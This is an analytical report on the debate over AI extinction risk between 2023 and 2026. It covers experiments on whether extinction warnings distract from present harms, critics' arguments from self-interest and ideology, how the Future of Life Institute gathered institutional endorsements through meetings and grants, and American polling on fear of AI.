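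The headlines about catastrophe did affect opinions. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. Their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group, was much less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Up 0.18 | – | Up 0.12, not significant |
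| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means that chance could plausibly explain the difference after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Only the 0.42-point fall in May clearly favours the critics, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

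The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. In the more careful text, Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Some people who fear extinction went further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

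The experiments cannot support that conclusion. Participants answered after reading five headlines, whereas critics worry about months of news coverage. More importantly, a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten without choosing between them, while a parliamentary committee that spends a week on superintelligence has one less week for hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result as evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

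No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also tested messages about AI, but to learn what makes people act. They argued that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. If so, the extinction warning may be too weak to distract many people.

### Distraction in government

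The evidence about governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few months after the 2023 warnings, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Funding for critics also continued. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023.

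*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that the warning did change European policy. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Two years later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement and, seconds afterwards, praised the American companies' "voluntary rules". Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

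This is the right kind of evidence for the distraction argument because it is about law. But the order of events does not show that the warning caused the retreat. The EU still passed the AI Act in 2024, and industry lobbying and American pressure would explain attempts to weaken it even if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare what legislators in several countries worked on before and after May 2023.

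### The argument from self-interest

Many critics thought the warning was a kind of advertisement, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. They argued that a future danger also makes the products on sale now seem harmless by comparison. If only the developers understand the danger, they added, lawmakers will have to ask them what the rules should be. They concluded that the public should distrust the warning because it benefits the people who gave it.

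In an essay quoted in Popular Science, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the people behind the statement were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", like someone who has no intention of fighting. AI Now Institute's *AI risks leading humanity to extinction experts warn* reports that Whittaker, who was president of the Signal Foundation and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, mocked them for overpromising their product.

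Kayser-Bril compares the AI companies with the tobacco companies, whose executives met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to call for more research into whether smoking was harmful. The article argues that AI executives instead emphasised a future danger to make existing ones look small. Kayser-Bril doubts that they planned this together and thinks they simply noticed that the message worked. But the article also mentions that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe, as one would expect if admitting to such a risk were bad for business. This makes the AI companies' behaviour harder to explain as a sales technique.

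Defenders of the warning can point to the many signatories who had nothing to sell, such as university researchers, former disarmament officials and Geoffrey Hinton, who had already left Google. Some people in the industry also thought the warning would cost them money. Casado (2023), a partner at the technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told the Senate forum in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* that "doomsday predictions" could cause panic and lead to "misguided regulations that could stifle innovation". Commercial interest is a poor guide to which side is right if it can explain both the warning and the attack on it.

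The critics have a stronger case about what the executives wanted done. Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman signed the 2023 statement, which committed them to nothing, but not the 2025 call for a ban. It is reasonable to conclude that executives preferred a warning without obligations. That is a reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it isn't evidence about whether a superintelligent system would be safe.

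### The argument from ideology

Other critics argue that the fear of extinction spread because of who held it. It developed among longtermists and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Both had wealthy supporters who could pay for research and campaigns. Longtermists also care so much about the vast number of people who might live in the future that, for them, even a small chance of extinction can outweigh suffering today. These critics infer that the alarm reflects a few donors' unusual ethics more than evidence about AI.

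PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021 and was the institute's largest listed donor. Mitchell told Reuters that the pause letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". A month after the extinction statement, the *Washington Post* described the danger as a hypothetical one from "the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who said the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

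Price replied that Stuart Russell, one of the leading voices behind the warning, was not a fringe figure and had given the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. Price is not a neutral judge, having co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute. But objecting to extinction does not require longtermism, since even a person who gave no weight to future generations would have reason to prevent the deaths of the eight billion people now alive.

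An idea's origins also cannot show that it is false, but donors can make an idea better known than it deserves and make a small group of like-minded people look like a wide consensus. The ideological argument is therefore a good reason to check how independent the supporters are. It would be stronger if everyone who accepted the warning shared the same ethics, but the Vatican departments that called for serious attention to the danger in 2025 reject posthumanism and based their case on human dignity.

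### Critics and the Pro-Human Declaration

Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a military drone contract, told Fast Company in 2023 that Hinton's alarm was a distraction from more pressing threats. A month later she described such fears as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Meyer (2023) heard her speak in Berlin that June and, in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, counted her position among the extreme ones in the debate, along with the belief that AI imperils civilisation.

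In March 2026 Whittaker endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration as an individual. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does not list the Signal Foundation among its organisations, and Whittaker added no comment there. Much of the text addresses complaints that she and other critics had made. Its principles oppose AI monopolies, the companies' influence over their own regulators and the exploitation of data about people's emotions. A principle on "capability honesty" requires companies to describe accurately what their systems can do, which is a sensible remedy for anyone who thinks executives overpromise.

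The conditional ban on superintelligence is harder to reconcile with a belief that superintelligence is a ghost story. But someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist gives up nothing by supporting a ban, and signatories only had to agree with the declaration's spirit. Whittaker may have become more worried since 2023, as many people have, but the signature is not evidence of that.

In May 2023, Robert Weissman, president of the American consumer group Public Citizen, asked Congress for a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until there was "a robust regulatory framework", according to Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*. Unlike the pause letter's demand, the moratorium had no fixed end date and covered the release of new systems, not their training. Weissman did not mention extinction, arguing instead that companies were in a competitive race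 that none felt able to leave.

That autumn, Weissman (2023) wrote in *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do* that scenarios in which AI puts its own needs above those of humans "can't be dismissed out of hand", but that other threats were much more immediate and certain. His examples included new biological weapons, the loss of tens of millions of jobs and deepfakes released just before an election. Public Citizen had thus given extinction a low priority without rejecting the possibility, so it had nothing to retract when it signed the declaration as an organisation. Weissman and his co-president, Lisa Gilbert, also signed personally.

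Public Citizen has remained just as suspicious of the companies. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others warned of a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks that use AI. In Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, JB Branch accused them of lobbying against rules that could help. Critics in 2023 had often used the companies' motives to cast doubt on a warning, but Branch took this one at face value and argued that a threat serious enough for urgent government action "is serious enough to demand binding rules".

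Common Cause does not appear to have taken a position on extinction in 2023. It says its own campaign is about deepfakes and election disinformation. The declaration lists democratic governance among the things at risk.

The Future of Life Institute had moved towards the critics as well. Hardin's release for the declaration quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, on systems that have "harmed children and ruined lives" and on power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires". Much of this matches DAIR's position in 2023. The institute also signed a statement on AI and workers that the Economic Policy Institute published, alongside Data & Society, Public Citizen and the Leadership Conference.

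| Critic or group | Position on extinction | On the declaration's list by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Too hypothetical to guide regulation | No |
| Data & Society | Its research director called the warnings a distraction | No |
| Leadership Conference | No mention in its letter of July 2026 | No |
| Public Citizen | Possible, but less certain than other threats | Yes, as an organisation |
| Common Cause | None found | Yes, as an organisation |
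| Whittaker | A distraction from real problems | Yes, as an individual |

AlgorithmWatch and the AI Now Institute are not on the list of organisations. The groups whose researchers had argued most directly against the warning mostly did not join, and the organisations that did had usually said little about it.

### The refusal in 2026

In September 2026, after several former employees of AI companies had warned of extinction, the socialist magazine Jacobin published a new version of the critics' case, Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here*. Marcetic accepts that people should worry about rogue agents and a future superintelligence, but argues that the debate is beside the point because AI already does immense harm as a "flawed, error-ridden technology".

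The main example is a military analyst who used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials discovered the error. Marcetic adds that a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten human survival.

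That example supports the warning more than Marcetic intends. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and The Elders also fear that leaders will start a nuclear war on a machine's mistaken advice, and they count this among their reasons for treating AI as a danger to humanity. Marcetic still disagrees with those who fear superintelligence, writing that AI is not "even remotely close" to that level. That claim is much harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2023. But a critic who thinks a faulty chatbot could help start a nuclear war has a reason to want human control of AI, whether or not superintelligence arrives.

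## How endorsements were won: interviews, meetings and money

The Future of Life Institute did much to bring churches, unions and other outsiders into the debate about superintelligence. Its staff invited leaders of these groups to private meetings, publicised some of their statements and paid for projects in their communities. One signatory of the Pro-Human Declaration, the Institute for Family Studies, received a grant of $550,000, though no document appears to show that anyone paid for a signature. Many institutions had worried about AI before the campaigners approached them, but mostly about its effects on work and human dignity. The demand to prohibit superintelligence seems to have come from the campaigners.

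### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the 2023 pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred who had public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Of the 143 people they contacted, 37 contributed in some form, 21 of them in interviews.

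Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted anybody on the list expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said he weighed up the text and signed because it matched his beliefs "on average".

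A large majority of these supporters of the letter did not expect an apocalypse, though they thought parts of the letter warned of one. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was an exception. He argued that nobody should develop powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humanity. The others talked more about false information, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots and the power of a few companies, and most mentioned job losses. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about how technology companies' content moderators are paid and treated. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had accused the letter's supporters of ignoring harms of this kind, so the two sides had more in common than their public dispute suggested.

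The signatories mainly wanted to draw attention to the risk. Some hoped to help the developers, because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Winfield wanted to reach governments, and said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. None of them wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about the rules. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to examine the training data and did not want OpenAI to stop its work, while Vardi and two others raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

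Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, without peer review, and they acknowledged its small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". Only about a quarter of the people they emailed replied, and signatories with an unusual story may have been keener to tell it. The interviewees approved how the paper portrayed them, which guards against misquotation but also let them soften what they had said. Most worked in technical fields, a few in areas such as law and philosophy, and none spoke for a church or a union.

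The study therefore can't explain why a union signed a statement three years later. A professor who signs a letter risks only a personal reputation, whereas a union president has to justify the decision to members. But the study does show that a signature may reveal little about belief, even when the signatories are experts and the text is short. An institution has at least as many reasons as an individual expert to sign something it only partly agrees with, and the Pro-Human Declaration made this easy by asking for agreement in spirit. Nobody appears to have interviewed the declaration's institutional signatories as systematically.

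### The meeting in New Orleans

Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, tested the idea for the declaration at a smaller meeting in Manhattan. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, told Nguyen that Tegmark had invited him to that meeting and to the main one in New Orleans. Hardin says the coalition wrote the declaration during several workshops and went to New Orleans to ratify it. At least one institution, the American Federation of Teachers, had helped write it before the New Orleans meeting.

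About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, organisers from the left of the Democratic Party and supporters of Donald Trump. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The guest list is still private, so outsiders can't check how many guests represented an institution or who declined the invitation.

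Nguyen puts the meeting in early January 2026, but *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is dated "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026". "Early January" also appears on the Institute for Family Studies website, but only because the institute reposted the opening of Nguyen's article. The organisers' date is almost certainly right, because it is more exact and they had to book the hotel.

If the meeting ended on 28 January, the organisers had only five weeks to collect institutional support before the launch on 4 March. Large unions and denominations usually put major questions to conventions, and the American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO did not hold theirs until the summer. So officers or small committees probably made most of the decisions to sign, perhaps after seeing earlier drafts.

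The organisers invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because companies tend to dominate such events through their size and money. By contrast, more than 100 prominent technologists attended the institute's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles for AI research that came out of it. Anthony Aguirre, another co-founder of the institute, told Nguyen that former colleagues now ran companies racing each other to build artificial general intelligence, and that the American government, which could have restrained them, was backing them.

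Keeping the companies out answered the complaint that AI executives write their own rules, and it made agreement easier by removing the people with the most to lose. The exclusion applied only to the meeting, and the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* now lists Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024, as one of four headline signatories. He had not signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so at least one executive has since accepted a similar demand.

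At least 94% of the roughly 90 people present approved each principle in the declaration. Allen was surprised at how quickly people agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and that AI systems should not become legal persons.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the organisers chose the guests and finished the text after the meeting. They may have dropped principles that did badly. The guests also voted as individuals, so a union official's vote didn't commit the union. Even so, the conditional ban on superintelligence passed with the rest, and any guest who thought the idea absurd could have said so. Javorsky kept hearing guests say that they would not have "the luxury" of debating other issues if they got this one wrong. They may have been thinking of human survival, but people also talk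 this way about democracy or their children's future.

### Advertising and grants

Allen told the guests in New Orleans that nobody could "engineer a pro-human movement" with money or media, and that people could only inspire one. Soon afterwards, on 9 February, the Future of Life Institute nevertheless announced Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. According to Hardin, the advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. All five states were electing a senator that November, though the institute is a charity and may not campaign for candidates. The advertisements were aimed at voters, so they probably won few institutional signatures directly, but a union or church leader can sign more comfortably when members are already worried.

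The institute has also paid organisations to reach particular groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* describes a programme that offered up to $5 million in grants of $100,000 to $500,000 and was open to applicants until February 2025. The institute argued that lawmakers understood the dangers of AI but were "not convinced of widespread concern" and felt too little pressure to resist the technology companies. It wanted to fund professional organisers who could show that the concern existed. Recipients included projects for parents, Buddhists, students and unions.

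Blueprint for Free Speech, which defends whistleblowers, received a grant to "mobilize trade unions" in Germany and Greece against the misuse of AI, according to Granted AI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a listing on a grant-search site. The grant probably funded the project described in Blueprint for Free Speech's *WAVE*, although that project covers Germany and France. WAVE stands for Workers' Action on Value-Aligned AI, which uses the language of alignment research. Project staff attend union congresses and offer to help German union members submit resolutions on AI risks to local and national bodies.

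Blueprint warns workers about familiar dangers, such as software that rates employees by their mouse clicks or rejects an applicant whose CV suggests union membership. The project shows how campaigners' money could help produce a resolution that seems to come entirely from within a union. It also shows how an organisation that knows unions turns a funder's concern about uncontrollable AI into a concern about management. There is no sign that the project has led a union to warn of extinction.

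Another grant from the programme helped pay for teaching materials for evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announces discussion guides, short videos and a website showing congregations how to comment on public policy. These are ordinary advocacy tools, and the organisers openly named the Future of Life Institute as their funder.

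### The call for religious projects

A later Future of Life Institute programme, *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges*, was only for religious groups and offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. Applicants had to propose "red lines", meaning uses or kinds of AI they considered morally unacceptable. The institute let them choose their own, but it gave as an example the objection to uncontrollable machines in the evangelical leaders' letter to Trump, and recommended red lines "above all, to avoid systems that are uncontrollable".

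The institute's list of suggested subjects included how religious communities should respond to a loss of control over AI "and even our potential extinction". It also included the dignity of work, lonely people's dependence on chatbots and the freedom to refuse technology on religious grounds, so a group could win a grant without mentioning extinction.

The institute chose 16 projects. Presbyterian clergy would learn about subjects ranging from child safety to "existential questions". Islamic scholars in the Middle East and North Africa would write a declaration of principles, and a team in India would seek a consensus statement from a Hindu perspective. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, planned an event in Washington to celebrate Pope Leo's encyclical and unite Catholics opposed to "inhuman powerful AI". Another project comes from a network of around 350 churches in more than 120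 countries, which intends to set red lines for AI. That description fits the World Council of Churches. So far, only one of its commissioners is on the declaration's list, having signed in a personal capacity.

These projects will make future religious statements harder to interpret, and readers will need to know who paid for each one. If several faiths announce in 2027 that nobody should build uncontrollable AI, they may have reached that view separately, but some of them will have taken money from a funder that asked for red lines and supplied a model.

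### Did any endorser receive money?

The clearest case is the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American think tank that supported the declaration at its launch. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists the think tank's project "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", and Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) gives the amount as $550,000. The think tank therefore had the grant, or the promise of it, before it signed. In the press release, Hardin quoted only one supporter from outside the Future of Life Institute, Michael Toscano, who directs the think tank's work on technology and families.

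The grant was for a project on AI and family life, and nothing in the published description makes it conditional on a signature. The funder presumably chose the think tank for its earlier work on how technology affects children and marriage. But receiving half a million dollars from a campaigner gives the think tank a reason to stay on good terms with that funder, so its signature is weaker evidence of independent support than one from an organisation without such a grant.

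The Elders also received money, but their grant from the Future of Life Institute came after they had called AI an existential threat in May 2023. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* includes their Long-View Leadership project, for which Future of Life Institute's *The Elders* (2025) records $294,160. This grant can't explain the 2023 statement, though it may have helped them keep the subject on their agenda. Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation* (2023) records $150,000 for a campaign and symposium on existential threats, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for events on the same theme. The Elders count climate change and nuclear war among these threats, so none of the grants was for AI alone.

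No document appears to show that the Future of Life Institute paid the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute or the Congress of Christian Leaders. The teachers' union signed the declaration even though AI companies fund its training academy, which suggests that money is a poor guide to what a large institution will endorse.

The published grants are an incomplete record, however. The institute writes that it has also supported religious work through contracts, and that it sometimes pays through other funds. Grantable, which compiles charities' tax filings, lists the institute's ten largest recipients of 2024. None is a church or a union, but two, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and CAF America, pass donors' money on to other charities. The Elders are missing from the list, although their $294,160 would have ranked sixth. That money may have gone through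 one of these intermediaries or fallen into another tax year, and other grants could have gone unnoticed for the same reasons.

The timing of the grants could also have given religious groups an incentive to endorse the declaration, even without any payment. Groups had to apply by 2 February 2026, and the institute planned to announce its decisions in May. Between those dates it published the declaration and invited organisations to endorse it. A group waiting for a decision might have thought that signing would help its application. There is no evidence that any group signed for that reason, but it would be worth comparing the applicants with the signatories.

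### Where the institute's money comes from

The institute's own money has come largely from people who made fortunes in technology. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced research grants of about $7 million, funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy then gave the institute between $100,000 and $250,000 a year for its general work from 2017 to 2020. These sums and the Musk Foundation's later gift were much smaller than the 2021 donation from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, who gave cryptocurrency then worth more than $600 million.

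A gift that large helps explain how a fairly small charity can run a national advertising campaign while funding churches on several continents. It also gives some support to critics who say a few donors have made fear of AI more prominent than it would otherwise be. Their argument is weaker for the institutions that signed the declaration. A teachers' union and a conservative family institute don't share the ethics of cryptocurrency investors, and each had its own reasons to sign.

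### Meetings with religious leaders

The Future of Life Institute had been courting religious leaders since at least 2024. By its estimate, about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion, yet religious views are largely absent from discussions of AI strategy. The institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* lists its events, many led by William Jones, who runs its work with religions. In November 2024 the institute helped to organise a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja, who agreed that they should lead in deciding Nigeria's direction on AI. In July 2025 it supported a consultation in Nairobi for 25 African bishops and archbishops, where Jones led sessions on the threats from the race to build artificial general intelligence.

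According to the log, Johnnie Moore launched the evangelical leaders' letter to Trump on 21 May 2025 at a conference at the Catholic University of America, where Tegmark sat on the same panel and Jones moderated. The Future of Life Institute hosted and publicised the letter, but that doesn't prove the institute wrote it. Perrigo notes that Moore had founded a public relations firm and so hardly needed help with publicity.

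Two of the religious initiatives in the G20 Interfaith Forum's inventory also have links to the institute. The Hindu leader Chinmay Pandya hosted a conference with the institute in Haridwar in September 2025, which Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn attended. That November, the Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit Gong spoke in Salt Lake City at a meeting run by Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint group. Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for that group. Neither link shows that Pandya or Gong took their views from the institute, but a reader of the inventory could easily mistake their work for wholly separate developments.

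### Silicon Valley and the Vatican

The Vatican had its own contacts with the technology industry long before the institute began this work. Since the 2010s, the Minerva Dialogues have brought technology executives and scientists to Rome for private discussions with theologians and church officials. Pope Francis addressed the participants on 27 March 2023, five days after the date on the pause letter. He spoke about human dignity, inequality and the danger of judging people by their data, which are also discussed at length in *Antiqua et Nova*.

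The discussions are private, so it is hard to say what the Church learned from them. They probably familiarised the Vatican departments with AI companies' ambitions, and perhaps with researchers' fears about human survival. They also gave the companies regular access to an institution that might one day criticise them. Few unions or other churches had similar contact with the companies.

Tegmark went to the Vatican in October 2024 to speak at the Builders AI Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute, he urged the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between useful AI tools and the pursuit of a "digital god" that people might be unable to control. Three months later, the Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, which warns against treating AI as a substitute for God. The timing is weak evidence that Tegmark influenced the warning, because idolatry is one of the oldest subjects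 in Christian teaching and such a long document must have been well under way by the time he spoke.

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of AI systems, appeared at the launch of Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026, even though Leo had written harshly about the industry. Olah's appearance can't have changed the text, which Leo had signed ten days earlier, although Anthropic may have talked to Vatican officials before then. If anyone at the company did try to persuade Leo to warn about superintelligence, they seem to have failed, because the encyclical never uses the word. The appearance is better evidence that the Vatican is willing to deal with AI companies than that they influence its teaching.

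### Recruitment or parallel concern

Institutions outside technology may have joined the campaign because campaigners brought them an idea they would not otherwise have taken up, or because they were already worried and the campaigners merely gave them something to sign. Randi Weingarten preferred the second explanation when she spoke of "parallel tracks", though a union leader is unlikely to describe her own union as recruited.

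Records show plenty of concern about AI before the campaign. In April 2019, evangelical leaders issued a statement on AI through the Southern Baptists' policy arm. Russell Moore, its president at the time, said in a news release that no issues "keep me awake at night" like those surrounding technology and AI (quoted in Christianity Today, 2019). The AFL-CIO set up its Technology Institute in 2021, according to WorkingNation's *What should the guardrails around AI be?*, and later won money from a family endowment to expand the work.

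| Institution | Earlier record on AI | Known contact with the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelical leaders | Statement of principles, April 2019 | Letter to Trump, May 2025 |
| AFL-CIO | Technology Institute, 2021 | The Tech Institute's signature, March 2026 |
| Vatican | Francis's address to the Minerva Dialogues, March 2023 | Tegmark's talk, October 2024 |
| The Elders | Statement on AI as an existential threat, May 2023 | Joint open letter, February 2024 |
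| American Federation of Teachers | Weingarten at a Senate forum, 2023 | Talks with Tegmark before the declaration |

Each institution was interested in AI before its first known contact with the Future of Life Institute, though earlier contacts may have gone unrecorded. Only The Elders' early statement was about a threat to humanity's existence; the other institutions' early records are about human dignity, work and democracy. The Elders cited the extinction statement, so campaigners had influenced them by publishing it, even if nobody approached them directly.

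Interest in AI among religious groups also extends well beyond the institute's network. Heinzekehr's *Institute for Ethics and the Common Good awards faith and AI* reports that the University of Notre Dame gave more than $800,000 to 12 organisations for work on the ethical and spiritual implications of AI, after over 160 had applied. Chow's *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Christian leaders were pressing lawmakers to set limits on the technology. That was seven months after the letter to Trump, so the campaigners may have prompted some of this pressure.

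The evidence that campaigners recruited institutions is strongest on superintelligence. The American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed a declaration that included the conditional ban on superintelligence, but the teachers' union and the AFL-CIO both left superintelligence out of their own resolutions that summer. If they had arrived at the demand independently, it would probably have appeared in those resolutions. It seems that the institutions had their own worries about AI and the campaigners persuaded them to add this demand.

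An institution can sincerely believe a statement that a campaigner recruited it to sign. Institutions, like people, usually first hear about a distant danger from somebody who wants them to act on it. But because of this recruitment, 300 signatures on a campaigner's text shouldn't be counted as 300 separate judgements that superintelligence is dangerous.

Better evidence could help separate parallel concern from the effects of money and organising. Early drafts and emails would show who first wrote the sentence about machines that nobody knows how to control, and the minutes of a union's executive board would show whether anyone raised superintelligence before Tegmark called. Researchers could also compare the religious groups that won the institute's grants with those it turned down, since both were interested enough to propose red lines. If the unsuccessful applicants go on to issue similar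 warnings, parallel concern would look more likely, but if only the funded groups do, money and organising would look like the main reason. Notre Dame's grantees offer another comparison, because they are studying AI with a different funder's money.

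## What the public thinks: polls and experiments

Many Americans already feared that AI could end humanity when most institutions had not yet taken a position on it, so the institutions did not create that fear. In April 2023, before the extinction statement, 46% of adults said they were concerned that AI would end the human race. A different poll in September 2026 found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but part of the difference comes from the wording. Larger shares worry about privacy, false information and misuse of AI. The main polls do not report the views of churchgoers, union members or doctors separately, so they are weak evidence of whether leaders who signed a warning spoke for their members.

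### A question repeated since 2023

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans the same question several times. On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In total, 46% were concerned, with 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In November, it found 43% among 1,989 adults. By the end of 2024, the figure had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. Chance might explain the first drop of three points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole fall of ten points.

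YouGov reported that concern grew again after March 2025, and by September 2026 the question divided Americans politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals may have become warier of AI companies because the Trump administration was backing those companies, but the percentages can't show the reason.

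In the meantime, Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and several evangelical leaders had called for a ban on superintelligence. If they had been shaping conservative opinion on extinction, conservatives would probably have become more worried. Their appeals may still have kept worry from falling, or persuaded people who oppose superintelligence for other reasons.

YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys, and weights their answers to match the population. Such opt-in polls can be badly wrong. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a survey of a randomly recruited panel. Trends are more reliable than single figures, though, because a bias that stays the same from one poll to the next does not affect the change between them.

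### The polls of September 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after a month of warnings about rogue AI agents. Quinnipiac asked adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted by Roser). Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac's interviewers call random telephone numbers rather than relying on people who sign up to take surveys.

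Quinnipiac's 73% is the share of Americans concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, not the share who expect extinction. Somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand can still be somewhat concerned. YouGov uses starker wording, asking people to imagine that AI "will cause" the end. In its September poll, 61% of liberals, the more worried side, were concerned, well below Quinnipiac's figure for all adults. The wording probably explains much of that gap, though the two pollsters also recruit people differently.

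A similar gap appeared in 2023. That August the AI Policy Institute, a new advocacy group, commissioned YouGov to survey voters. According to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event and 72% wanted to slow it down. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on what appears to be the same survey, adds that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. Yet fewer than half of adults were concerned about that outcome when YouGov asked in April and November. People can believe something might happen without worrying about it, so a sponsor who wants a large majority will do better to ask whether it could happen than whether people are concerned.

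Two other polls from September 2026 had results similar to Quinnipiac's. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) appears to cover the same Politico poll as *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
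|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, August 2023 | Registered voters | Whether AI could someday threaten human existence | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| YouGov, November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 36% |
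| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
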